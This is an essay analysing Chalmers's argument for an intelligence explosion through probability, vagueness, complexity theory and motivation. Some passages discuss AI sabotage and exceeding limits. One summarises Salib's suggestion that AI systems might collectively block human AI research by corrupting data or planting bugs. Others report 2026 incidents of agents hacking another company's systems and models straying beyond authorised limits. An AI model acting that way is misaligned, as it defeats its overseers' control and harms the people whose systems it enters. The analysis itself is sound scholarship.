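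Whether a ratio makes sense also depends on the scale. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, gives the example of Elo ratings, which measure skill at chess. A player who is 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, whatever the two players' ratings. A rating of 2,800 does not mean twice the skill of a rating of 1,400, so ratios of Elo ratings mean little. But a fixed difference in Elo corresponds to a fixed ratio of odds. Winning 64% of the time means odds of 16 to 9, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by roughly the same factor.

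Chalmers concedes that if the argument succeeds with one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail with some rescaled version of that measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore accepts only measures that fit our intuitive judgments of intelligence well enough, and on which we could reasonably count a hundredfold increase as superintelligence. This restriction is sensible, but it means that "10% more intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the measure.

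Gains that shrink from one generation to the next threaten premise (ii) rather than premise (iii), because every step is by definition at least δ.

### What a long chain costs

The number of steps matters once we are unsure whether each will succeed. If each of 49 steps has a 99% chance of success, independently of the others, the chain has a 61% chance of succeeding. At 95% per step, that falls to 8%. For the chain to be more likely than not to succeed, each step needs a chance of about 98.6%.

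| Gain per step | Steps for a hundredfold increase | Chance of completing the chain at 99% per step | Chance at 95% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 | 1% | almost zero |
| 5% | 95 | 38% | under 1% |
| 10% | 49 | 61% | 8% |
| 20% | 26 | 77% | 26% |
| 50% | 12 | 89% | 54% |
| 100% | 7 | 93% | 70% |

The table makes small steps look worse than they probably are, because it gives a 1% improvement the same chance of success as a doubling. A smaller improvement should usually be easier. If each 5% step has a 99.5% chance of success, the chance that all 95 succeed is 62%, about the same as for 49 steps of 10% at 99% each. Splitting the same total improvement into smaller steps doesn't by itself make it riskier.

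Multiplying the chances is reasonable when each generation faces a new risk. For example, each successor may require a new idea, and finding one may be little evidence of whether the next can be found. Or each system may have different motives from its maker, so that AI_17 has no interest in building AI_18 even though the first 16 systems built successors.

But the steps often succeed or fail together. Suppose two people both put the chance of each step at 95%. One thinks the 49 steps are independent, so she should put the chance of the whole chain at 8%. The other is 95% confident that claim (c) is a general truth about intelligence and design, and sure that every step will succeed if it is. He should put the chance of the whole chain at 95%, almost twelve times her figure.

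Much of the doubt about claim (c) seems to be of this shared kind, because the claim concerns a general relation between intelligence and design. If the relation holds from AI_1 to AI_10, that is some evidence that it will hold from AI_10 to AI_20, though it could hold for thirty generations and then fail at a ceiling. A realistic estimate will probably combine both kinds of doubt. Someone who is 80% confident in claim (c), and who also sees a separate 1% risk at each step, should give the chain about a 49% chance.

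Other risks depend on how long the chain takes rather than on how many steps it has. If there is a 1% chance each year of a war that ends the research, the chance of finishing the chain without such a war is 37% if it takes 98 years and 96% if it takes four.

Most of these dangers are defeaters, so the conclusion could be true even if a war interrupts the chain at AI_3. But we can use the conclusion to predict what will happen only if no defeater occurs at any of the 49 steps, which is less likely the more steps there are.

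Simple multiplication may be too pessimistic, for two reasons. First, a failed attempt need not end the chain, because AI_n or another copy of it can try again. If each attempt independently has an even chance of success, seven attempts bring the chance for that step above 99%, though retrying doesn't help if the obstacle is a ceiling on intelligence. Second, a chain that breaks partway still leaves its latest system behind. With a 95% chance of success at each step, the chain is more likely than not to get through 13 steps, producing a system about three and a half times as intelligent as AI_1. Such a system would still be a cause for concern, even though it falls short of the hundredfold standard for AI++.

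### The speed explosion

The induction gives an order of events but no dates. If each step took two years, 49 steps would take 98 years, which is too long for the "within decades" of the amplification premise. To support this timing, Chalmers also assumes that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than our own, so that the later steps will go much faster than the step from humans to AI+. Vinge had expected the same in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), writing that more intelligent entities would create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale".

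The steps don't have to shorten by much. If the first step takes two years and each later step takes 5% less time than the one before, the 49 steps take about 37 years in total.

The speed explosion is a more extreme idea with a separate argument. Chalmers traces it to Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that progress would speed up in proportion to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. Lower costs would allow more artificial scientists, who would lower costs further.

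He expressed this in two equations. Let c be the size of the community of computer scientists, human and artificial, with the original human community counted as 1. Let x be the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial scientists. Then:

- dc/dt = Rx, so the community grows at the rate of spending times what each dollar buys.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac, so the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. A is about 0.173, which gives a halving of cost every four years when c is 1.

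Together they give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because c is squared, growth speeds up so sharply that c becomes infinite in a finite time at any rate of spending above zero. In his main example, artificial scientists equal in capacity to the whole human community cost $100 million, and people spend $10 million a year on them. In that case, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. With a tenth of that spending, it takes a little over 21 years, about twice as long.

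Solomonoff warned that infinities of this kind usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and he identified the continued fall in computing costs as the critical assumption. He still thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. His equations describe cheaper computing and more scientists, so they could all hold even if no single machine ever became more intelligent than a person, which is what AI+ requires.

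The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published a simpler version in 1996. A later edition, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (Yudkowsky 2001), raises the same question of what happens to the two-year doubling of computing speed once AI systems do the research. In the passage Chalmers quotes, speed doubles after every two years of the researchers' own working time, so infinitely many doublings again fit into four calendar years. Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity by 2021. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends.

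Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame combine the doubling of speed with a 10% gain in intelligence per generation, as Chalmers does. They start from an AI+ with an IQ of 150, with the caveat that IQ would presumably break down for superintelligence. The second machine has an IQ of 165 and arrives after two years, the third has 182 and arrives after three, and the ninth has 321 and arrives less than six days before the four years are over. Those eight steps little more than double the machine's intelligence, so the other 41 steps to a hundredfold increase all have to take place in the days that remain.

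The last of those 41 steps would take two years divided by 2 to the power 48, which is about 0.2 microseconds. In that time light travels about 67 metres, and a three-gigahertz processor completes fewer than 700 cycles. To do two years' work in that time, AI_49 would have to run about 280 trillion times as fast as AI_1. It could not build a factory or carry out an experiment. The doubling must therefore stop well before the 49th step. Even so, Chalmers thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits.

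A limit on speed makes little difference to the total time. Suppose the machines stop getting faster once they are about a thousand times as fast as AI_1, which takes ten doublings. Each later step then takes about 17 hours, and the full 49 steps take four years and one month. The first few generations take up almost all of that time, so the argument for a rapid chain doesn't need the infinite series.

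It matters much more whether all of each step speeds up. Besides thinking, designing a successor may involve making chips and running experiments, which don't go faster just because the designer does. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if the engineers at the chip company Intel could only use computers from 1998. He thought it would be badly wrong to expect their progress to drop to about the 1998 rate. Human engineers do much of their work in their heads, so slower computers should hold them back less than proportionately. An artificial engineer would think faster on a faster computer, but the factory would not speed up in the same way. If each generation needs three months of construction on top of its thinking time, the 49 steps take about 16 years, which is still within decades. If each needs two years of construction, they take about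 a century, however fast the machines think.

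## Small steps, vague levels and the paradox of the heap

Philosophers have reason to distrust arguments that reach a distant conclusion by many small steps, because the sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, is such an argument. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap. If one grain doesn't, then two don't, and if two don't, then three don't. After 999,999 such steps, we conclude that a million grains don't make a heap, which is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997), the puzzle probably dates to Eubulides in the fourth century BC and takes its name from *soros*, Greek for "heap".

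Chalmers's argument from AI+ to AI++, for example by 49 steps of 10%, looks like the paradox of the heap. The resemblance is closest if we state the paradox as he states his argument, using one general premise and mathematical induction instead of separate steps about grains.

| | The heap | The amplification argument |
|---|---|---|
| Start | One grain does not make a heap. | There is an AI_1. |
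| General premise | If n grains do not make a heap, n + 1 grains do not. | If there is an AI_n, then absent defeaters there will be an AI_(n+1). |
| Result of the induction | No number of grains makes a heap. | Absent defeaters, there will be an AI_n for every n. |
| Distant conclusion | A million grains do not make a heap. | Absent defeaters, there will be AI++. |
| Support for the general premise | One grain makes no difference. | Each system is at least δ more intelligent than its maker, so it can build something better still. |

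They differ in the last row. We accept the heap's premise because a single grain seems too small a change to matter. Philosophers call this feature of vague words tolerance. The amplification premise depends on each change being large enough to matter, so nobody would defend it by saying that AI_2 is so similar to AI_1 that if one exists, the other must.

A closer parallel is a farmer who adds one grain to a pile every minute. Whenever the pile has n grains, it will soon have n + 1, so it will eventually become a heap. This reasoning is sound unless the farmer stops or runs out of wheat.

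Someone who doubts the amplification premise because no small improvement could produce a superintelligence is relying on a sorites. The reasoning is that AI_1 is not superintelligent, and if a system is not superintelligent, one that is 10% more intelligent isn't either, so AI_50 is not superintelligent. This argument has the three features that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires of a sorites: an ordered series, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a description that is true of the first member and false of the last. The conclusion is false because AI_50 would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as any human. The premise's defenders only seem at first to be making this mistake.

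Development in small steps might also be harder to stop than a single leap to AI++. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington describes a "mañana paradox", in which an unwelcome task can always wait one more day. Similarly, a government that meant to halt development before AI++ could decide at every generation that another 10% increase would do no harm, and so end up allowing AI++.

### Where AI+ and AI++ begin

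AI_1 is supposed to be the first AI+, but if engineers improve their systems gradually, there may be no clear first. Suppose the most intelligent human scores between 100 and 105, depending on how we weigh different abilities. Engineers build systems that score 98, 101, 104 and 107, each of which designs the next. It is unclear whether the systems that score 101 and 104 count as AI+.

Chalmers allows AI_1 to be any AI+ that surpasses its creator, so we can skip the doubtful cases and start from the system at 107, which is AI+ on any of these weightings. This solves the problem of the border, but gradual development makes δ small. The system at 107 is only about 3% more intelligent than its maker, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes 162 steps.

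AI++ doesn't need a sharp border either. Suppose reasonable people put the threshold anywhere from 50 to 200 times AI_1's intelligence. With steps of 10%, the chain passes the lowest threshold at the 42nd step and the highest at the 56th, so people could disagree about whether superintelligence had arrived for only 14 steps. If each step took two years, they could differ by 28 years about when it arrived. The disagreement would also matter if the chain ended in the disputed range, but it would then be only about what to call the last system, since everyone could agree on what that system was able to do.

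### Steps that shrink

McDermott's objection concerns the size of the steps. Chalmers quotes him as saying that the argument is unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". (The journal printed a faulty draft of McDermott's commentary after a miscommunication with him, and he later posted a corrected version online.)

Suppose AI_1 builds a system 10% more intelligent than itself, that system builds one 5% more intelligent still, and the gains keep halving. Every system improves on its maker, yet none is more than about 21% more intelligent than AI_1. The AI researcher Toby Walsh made a similar point, which Roman Yampolskiy quotes in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017): a system might improve itself infinitely many times while the total change in its intelligence stayed bounded.

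Chalmers replies that McDermott overlooks the definition of δ, which sets a minimum size for every step. If δ is 10%, the first successor in the example counts as AI_2, but the next one gains only 5% and so doesn't count as AI_3. The chain therefore stops at AI_2, and the example gives no reason to doubt that endless steps of at least δ would add up to superintelligence.

He is right about the definition, but the definition doesn't make McDermott's scenario any less likely. It only moves the doubt from premise (iii), whether the improvements add up to enough, to premise (ii), whether AI_2 can build an AI_3 at all. Chalmers accepts that people can question premise (ii), and says only that McDermott's formal point gives them no reason to. That seems correct, because whether real gains shrink depends on how much a more intelligent designer can achieve, not on the mathematics of shrinking series.

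Even if the gains do shrink exponentially, the limit could be very high. Suppose the first gain is 10% and each later gain is 1% smaller than the one before, so the second is 9.9% and the third about 9.8%. The limit is then about 17,000 times AI_1's intelligence, and the chain passes the hundredfold mark after 65 steps, compared with 49 at a constant 10%. Chalmers's argument with δ at 10% doesn't cover this chain, because the second gain is already too small. A lower δ doesn't help. At 5%, for instance, the argument needs 95 steps, but the gains stay that large for only 69. So a chain can reach AI++ even when premise (ii) is false.

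Gains can shrink toward zero and still add up without limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) considers a system that gains 1 unit the first time around, ½ the second, ⅓ the third and so on. The sum of these gains eventually exceeds any number. He calls the requirement that capability grow without bound the "boundlessness condition".

A total that grows without limit can still grow very slowly. If AI_1's successor gains a tenth of AI_1's score, the next system gains a twentieth of that score, the next a thirtieth, and so on, it takes 12,367 steps just to double AI_1's intelligence. Multiplying it by a hundred takes a number of steps that is 430 digits long. The amplification premise depends on how far the gains add up within the number of generations that could actually happen. Whether the total has a limit is a poor guide to that, since the bounded series above reaches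 AI++ in 65 steps and this unbounded one never would in practice.

### A failure that nobody can locate

The heap's general premise seems true for every number we try, and it still leads to a falsehood. The main theories of vagueness explain this in different ways:

- **Epistemicism**, which Timothy Williamson defends, holds that vague words have sharp borders that we cannot discover. Perhaps 57 grains don't make a heap and 58 do. The general premise is then simply false, and we don't know where it fails.
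- **Supervaluationism**, which Kit Fine developed, holds that our use of a vague word leaves open several ways of making it precise, and that a statement is true if it is true on all of them. Each way puts a border somewhere, so it is true that some grain makes the difference. But they put it in different places, so there is no particular grain of which this is true.
- **Degree theories** hold that "this is not a heap" becomes gradually less true as the pile grows. On one common version, if its truth falls evenly from 1 to 0 over a million grains, each step falls short of complete truth by about a millionth, and the shortfalls add up.

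On all three theories, we can't establish the general premise by finding each step plausible on its own. The same caution applies to AI. If we were asked whether AI_17 could build something better than itself, most of us would imagine a brilliant designer and say yes. We would say yes about AI_30 for the same reason, so the second answer adds no evidence to the first. Someone who believes premise (ii) only because each step sounds plausible has little support for it.

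However, a break in the chain would not be paradoxical. Many philosophers doubt that a single grain separates heaps from other piles, because nothing seems to fix so exact a border. If AI_30 cannot build AI_31, though, there will be an ordinary explanation, such as a limit on what any design can do. Epistemicism is a good model in one respect, since the break exists whether or not we know where it is. But epistemicists think the border of "heap" is unknowable, while AI_30 could discover the break by trying to build AI_31 and failing.

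A sceptic therefore doesn't have to name the step that fails. Most people are confident that nobody will ever run 100 metres in five seconds, though they couldn't say what the final record will be. Chalmers can still ask why the limit should be near human intelligence. He thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution had come close to the limit of what is possible, and he notes that McDermott also found it implausible that the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation should be the maximum possible. This is a good reason to doubt that the chain stops at AI_2, but a weaker reason to doubt that it stops at AI_30. With steps of 10%, AI_30 would be about 16 times as intelligent as AI_1 and still well short of AI++.

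Supervaluationism is more useful when the doubt is about how to measure intelligence. Suppose AI_30 builds a system that is 15% better at mathematics and no better at anything else. This is a gain of 10% on a measure that gives mathematics two-thirds of the total weight, but only 7.5% on a measure that gives it half. If both measures are reasonable, there may be no fact about whether the new system is AI_31. Similar cases at later steps could leave no definite point at which the chain ends, even though it ends somewhere on every reasonable measure.

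Degree theories suggest a different danger, that each step might be very nearly right but the small errors might add up. In the heap argument they add up to a completely false conclusion, but in the AI argument they may hardly matter. If every system gains 9.9% instead of the promised 10%, premise (ii) is strictly false from the start, yet 49 steps multiply intelligence by 102, not far short of the promised 107.

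### Prinz's objection

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, it would also follow by induction that the singularity already exists, and that in this case we are doomed.

The induction can't show this by itself, because it only describes what happens once there is an AI_1. Prinz also needs Bostrom's simulation argument. As Chalmers reports the reasoning, if a singularity is likely, superintelligent beings will probably create simulated people, who will greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. We are therefore probably simulated ourselves, and the singularity that produced our makers has already happened. Prinz adds that our makers would probably destroy us before we reached AI++ and threatened them. Awret summarises Prinz's view as saying that either we are already uploads (minds running on a computer) and the singularity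 is here, or we are not and it will not come.

An earlier singularity would be strange but would not count against the amplification premise. If our makers are superintelligent because earlier systems built them, the premise has already held at least once. Prinz's argument is more damaging as a forecast, because it implies that a catastrophe, which is a defeater, will stop our own chain of AI systems before it reaches AI++.

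Chalmers has some sympathy with the simulation argument but doubts that any simulators would destroy us. He expects superintelligent beings to run millions of simulations at once, perhaps overnight, and collect the statistics at the end, so most simulations would run unobserved. He thinks the risk of a simulated intelligence escaping is greatest in simulations that someone is watching, and that the simulators could probably protect themselves from the unobserved ones. He concludes that if our simulation is unobserved, our future is not under threat.

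That conclusion seems too quick, because makers who leave a simulation running overnight may switch it off in the morning, whether or not anything in it threatens them. Chalmers's reply removes one motive for ending our world, but it gives no reason to think the simulation would run long enough for us to reach AI++.

Prinz also suggests that we may destroy ourselves by more familiar means, such as disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers answers "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and is content with the conclusion that there will be a singularity if no defeater prevents it.

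## Why each step needs an intelligent agent

Unlike the number 18, AI_18 exists only if somebody builds it. Chalmers's argument by mathematical induction therefore depends on his assumption that each AI system, absent defeaters, will do what it is able to do.

In a footnote, Chalmers explains the assumption that someone will do something if they have the capacity, are sufficiently motivated and are in reasonably favourable circumstances. So at each step the current AI, say AI_17, must be able to design something significantly better than itself, have a goal that building it would serve, and have the chips, energy and freedom to go ahead. Chalmers calls a lack of motive a motivational defeater and a lack of means a situational defeater. A lack of capacity would instead make the amplification premise false.

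A capacity can go unused for a long time. Most countries able to build nuclear weapons, for example, have never built any. Chalmers himself thinks the most likely defeaters, meaning whatever would keep AI systems from using their capacity to build more intelligent ones, are motivational.

### Whether a maker can surpass itself

People can build something better than themselves in at least one skill, since those who write the best chess programs lose to them. For that skill, it is wrong to argue that nobody can design something more intelligent than themselves because the design would already have to be in the maker's head. But someone could build a better chess player than themselves and still be unable to build a better designer.

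Aleksander held that designing a system more intelligent than humans requires complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thought. Chalmers replied that engineers could emulate a brain by brute force and work out the theory later, by experimenting on the emulation. Machine learning and artificial evolution might also produce intelligence by a route quite different from ours. Today's AI models support this reply, because their developers train them without understanding in detail how they work.

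Bringsjord's argument from the theory of computation is more formal. He distinguishes what an ordinary computer can do, given unlimited time and memory, from what a more powerful "super-Turing" machine could do. A super-Turing machine might, for example, decide for every program whether it will ever finish running, which Turing proved no ordinary computer can do. Nor can an ordinary computer write a program that does it, because running the first program and then the second would itself be an ordinary computation. He concludes that a chain starting from ordinary AI never reaches AI++. He also argues that humans can do more than any ordinary computer and AI cannot, so AI can never even match us.

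Chalmers gives two replies to each argument. The first is that ordinary machines can differ enormously in intelligence. This is enough to defend the amplification premise, because the definition of AI++ doesn't require it to be super-Turing.

His second reply is that the proof covers only what a computer can create from its internal resources and its digital inputs and outputs. If super-Turing processes are physically possible, an ordinary AI system could observe them and issue instructions that lead to the assembly of a super-Turing machine. Similarly, an ordinary computer can direct a robot to build a device that records radioactive decay. If decay is truly random and the device ran for ever, it would almost certainly produce a sequence that no program could generate.

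Chalmers replies to the second argument that Bringsjord's commentary gives no reason to place humans above the ordinary level. Bringsjord has relied elsewhere on arguments from Gödel's theorem, but Chalmers thinks those arguments fail. And if humans do have super-Turing powers, Chalmers gives the same answer he gave to Penrose, that engineers might use the natural process behind those powers in a machine.

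### McDermott's theorem

McDermott's objection comes from complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is in the class P if some program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the cube. It is in NP if a program can *check* a proposed solution that quickly.

For example, suppose we have a list of 100 numbers and want to know whether some of them add up to a given total. Checking a proposed selection takes a moment. But there are about 10^30 possible selections, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast general method for solving them.

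McDermott (2012) argued against extendible methods in *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*. *Theorem (informal statement)*, his technical report of the same year, states that no such methods exist unless P = NP. He requires each round of an extendible method to produce a program that quickly solves every problem up to a certain size in one of the hardest families in NP, and this size must grow with each round. If such a method existed and each round was quick, we could solve a problem of any size by running enough rounds and then using the resulting program. This would be a fast general method, so P would equal NP.

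That is a much stronger requirement than Chalmers's. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on AI risk at the Singularity Institute, agreed that P and NP probably differ, but replied that an intelligence explosion needs only a program that improves itself until it vastly outperforms humans. This seems right, because humans have no fast general method for the hardest problems in NP either. A delivery company plans good routes without finding the best ones, and a machine could plan far better routes without finding the best ones either.

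Muehlhauser later reported that McDermott accepted this reply, though he acknowledged that it didn't answer everything in McDermott's paper. One remaining doubt was whether real methods are extendible enough, but the case for the amplification premise doesn't depend on that. Chalmers also notes that McDermott allows for AI+ and doubts only AI++, so they disagree about how far the chain goes.

### Why a system might not build its successor

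People usually expect AI_1 to design a better system if it can, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives this reason for thinking that AI systems will probably improve themselves if they can. An emergency could also provide the motive. In John Campbell's 1932 story *The Last Evolution*, which Chalmers thinks may be the closest that early science fiction comes to an intelligence explosion, humans under attack by aliens build systems that design ever more intelligent systems until they can win the war.

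Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the usual reason overlooks a danger to the system itself. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, starts from the standard argument that advanced AI threatens humans. A capable system can have almost any goal, most goals give it a reason to gather resources and protect itself, and it is hard to give a system exactly the goals its makers intend. None of these claims depends on the maker being human. An AI system that builds a more intelligent one therefore runs the same risk as we do. (Salib writes of AI systems' fears and desires, but says that his argument needs only systems that act as if they had them.)

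Suppose a system whose goal is making paper clips builds a more capable system to collect steel. The new system may take its maker's hardware apart for the metal. Giving it a copy of the paper-clip goal might not help. If each system gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, the two compete for the same steel, and the new system is better at competing.

The maker could instead tie both systems to a single score, so that every clip counts for both. Salib replies that a trained system's score may not be its goal. In one experiment he describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in an environment that always had more chests than keys. They then moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests. It still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Similarly, a system rewarded for making paper clips might acquire the goal of bending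 metal. If its successor casts clips instead, the score goes up, but the maker's goal is not met. To prevent this, the maker would have to find its real goals among billions of parameters and transfer them to the successor, which nobody knew how to do when Salib wrote.

Salib thinks that whether a system would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: noticing the risk that a better system might have different goals, improving itself, and aligning a successor (giving it the goals its maker intends). He expects them in that order. To notice the risk, a system needs to know little more than that it has goals and that a better system might not share them. To improve itself, it also needs to do advanced research. Alignment is hardest, because an aligned system is a rare kind of capable system. Salib points out that most humans can understand the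 risk, few can improve AI, and none has solved alignment.

A system that acquired the abilities in this order would not improve itself until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". No plateau was visible by late 2026, but people rather than AIs were still deciding whether to build the next model, so the prediction has not been fairly tested.

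Three of the six possible orders lead to immediate improvement without limit, and in each the system can align its successors before it notices any risk. Salib considers these orders unlikely. He adds that if alignment were that easy, humans would probably be safe too, either because we would soon solve it ourselves or because capable systems would tend to become aligned without special effort.

When Salib posted a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, several readers replied that a system could improve itself without creating a rival. It could install faster processors or more memory, add a calculator or a search engine, or train narrow systems to act as its "fingers". It could also copy itself and delete the copies after a short time. Another reader suggested the system could change itself gradually, check the results and restore a backup if its goals shifted.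 Salib answered that a system whose goals had shifted would protect its new goals and so would not restore the backup. He agreed that some improvements are safer than others, but thought the safer ones were less likely to transform what a system can do.

His answer is stronger against Chalmers's premise than it might seem, because most of the safe improvements on the readers' list increase speed or the number of copies, which Chalmers doesn't count as intelligence. A cautious AI_1 could make itself a thousand times as fast and run a million temporary copies without taking the step to AI_2, and the chain would stop at AI_1.

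The argument is weaker about which goals AI systems will have. Salib thinks that systems trained by reward will usually have goals that refer to themselves, such as maximising the metal that *this* system bends, because rewarding a system for what others do teaches it very little. But Chalmers imagines systems that value scientific progress and build successors that value it too. Such a system might not object to being replaced. Salib concedes that a system might gladly accept replacement by a successor perfectly aligned with its priorities.

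Developers will also choose among systems. A company that wants AI to help build its next model has little use for one that refuses, and will probably retrain it. The systems that do the research might therefore be the ones least concerned about their successors' goals. Salib could still be right about what would be in a system's interests, but those interests may not determine what the system does.

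### Whether one willing AI+ is enough

Someone might reply to all these doubts about motive that one AI+ is enough, if it greatly values creating more intelligent systems. Chalmers accepts this may be right if that system is the first AI+. If others exist before it, they may be able to control it and block the path to AI++.

Having more AI+ systems can make it more likely that at least one is willing to build AI++. If 20 companies each built an AI+ and each system had an independent 10% chance of being willing, there would be an 88% chance that at least one was. But the chances may be far from independent, since companies that use similar training methods could produce 20 willing systems or none.

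A willing AI_1 also guarantees at most one step, because AI_2 and each later system must be willing too. If AI_1 can pass on its values, its successors should be willing, but then AI_1 has solved alignment and no longer has Salib's reason for holding back. Otherwise, AI_2 might decide to stop. The reply therefore works best for systems that can align their successors, which were the least likely to be reluctant.

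Unwilling systems might also try to stop others from building more intelligent AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny", an AI+ that would monitor and prevent further attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers objected that a nanny is harder to build than an ordinary system of the same intelligence. By the time a nanny existed at one level, an ordinary system would probably exist at the next, and a single breakaway project could defeat the plan.

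Salib thinks AI systems might resist collectively even if no one built them to. People can end up in an arms race that none of them wants, because each expects the others to go ahead. AI systems might avoid this by showing one another their code, or by recognising that a rival is an exact copy and will choose as they do. The first such systems would also have the advantage of being few. In the shorter version, Salib suggests that AI systems might stop humans from building better AI, for instance by corrupting research data or planting bugs in code.

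One willing AI+ is enough to produce AI++ only if it has the means to build a successor and nobody stops it. This is most likely early on, when the AI+ has no equals, but at that stage it still depends on people for its computers.

### The people who now decide

People take each step until there is an AI+. When Chalmers discussed these issues at the US Military Academy at West Point, cadets and staff agreed that the government would not prevent the creation of human-level AI or AI+, because a ban would only make it more likely that a foreign power built it first.

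In 2026 two leading AI companies stopped some of their own work. After its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

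These pauses were delays of a few weeks, which make no difference on the scale of decades that Chalmers allows for each of his later premises. Even a two-week pause at each of 49 steps would add less than two years in total. Only pauses of several years at every step would make the premise's timing wrong, and even they would not break the chain.

OpenAI's next pause, in September, had no fixed end. The company stopped training its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). A conditional pause could become a defeater if nobody ever met the condition. That does not seem to have happened, since people were using a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was also available by then.

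Also in September, OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving the release did not itself delay the chain, because the model already existed and a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. The chain depends on whether the maker keeps building, and a decision about public release is very weak evidence of that.

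Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a more general slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment. The slowdown would be a defeater only if the coordination became strict enough to stop every capable developer for decades.

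By late 2026 there was no such coordination. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed one of its own models, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The point about one willing AI+ applies to companies too, because the chain can continue as long as one capable developer is willing and free to continue it. The pauses show that developers will stop briefly after an accident, but they are weak evidence about whether anyone would stop for good.

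### Who the maker is

Building a successor takes energy, money and computers. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, and accepts that this one might. He thinks foreseeable energy supplies will be enough for many generations of AI+, and that the systems will probably find further ways to use energy. They might not need new hardware for every step either. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that AI systems could become much more capable through better software on existing chips.

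A maker's means also include other people's knowledge and work, which raises the question of who AI_0 is. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), AI researcher François Chollet argued that no human brain has ever designed an intelligence greater than its own. He wrote that if people eventually build one, civilisation as a whole will have built it over many generations. He expected future AI systems to contribute to civilisation as people do, but he didn't expect any single system to design one more intelligent than itself.

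Chollet's evidence for the last claim is weak. Billions of people have lived without designing a greater intelligence, but nearly all lived before computers existed, and very few have tried. His observation about the maker is much more damaging. Suppose the best researcher at a company scores 100 for intelligence, and the whole company, with its computers and shared knowledge, scores 150. The company builds a system that scores 110. It is more intelligent than any person, so it counts as AI+.

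If AI_0 is the company, the system is less intelligent than its maker. Claim (c) covers only systems that are more intelligent than their makers, so the derivation cannot begin. If AI_0 is the best researcher, claim (c) does apply, but very little follows from it. Working alone, she might be able to build only a system that scores 60. A system 10% more intelligent than her could then build one that scores 66, which is far worse than itself.

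The natural reply is that developers can copy an AI system, unlike their best researcher. The computers that trained a large model can usually run many copies of it at once, so developers could add a thousand copies of the new system to their existing staff. The enlarged group should be at least as good at design as the old one. The relevant maker is then a group at every stage, first of people and later of people and machines.

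This reply seems largely right, and it fits what Chalmers calls a population explosion of artificial researchers. But copies share blind spots, and giving them different tasks and information might not remove these.

With this reply, the argument also has to show that each enlarged community will build an individual system that is better by at least the minimum step, because a population explosion is not an intelligence explosion. That depends on how much additional researchers improve the design, and not only on one mind's intelligence.

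We can avoid the false start by beginning the chain later, at the threshold Forethought discusses, where AI systems automate AI research and development. Systems that could do all of this work would replace the community that built them, so Chollet's objection would no longer apply. They might collectively outperform the company even if none was much better than its best researcher. An AI+ that beats every person by a small margin could fall well short of this threshold, especially if there were too few chips to run many copies.

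### Steps without a designer

Evolution turned much less intelligent animals into human beings without design or motive, so Salib's worry about motive and Chollet's question about the maker don't apply to it. Chalmers mentions evolution as an indirect example of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but he reserves "creation" in his argument for something more direct.

The restriction matters because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce a brain like ours, and variation and selection did not become better methods of design each time they produced a cleverer animal. In Chalmers's chain, each new system designs the next, so an improvement in one generation can help with the next. Engineers can run artificial evolution much faster than nature, but if the procedure stays the same, the search does not improve as it produces better systems.

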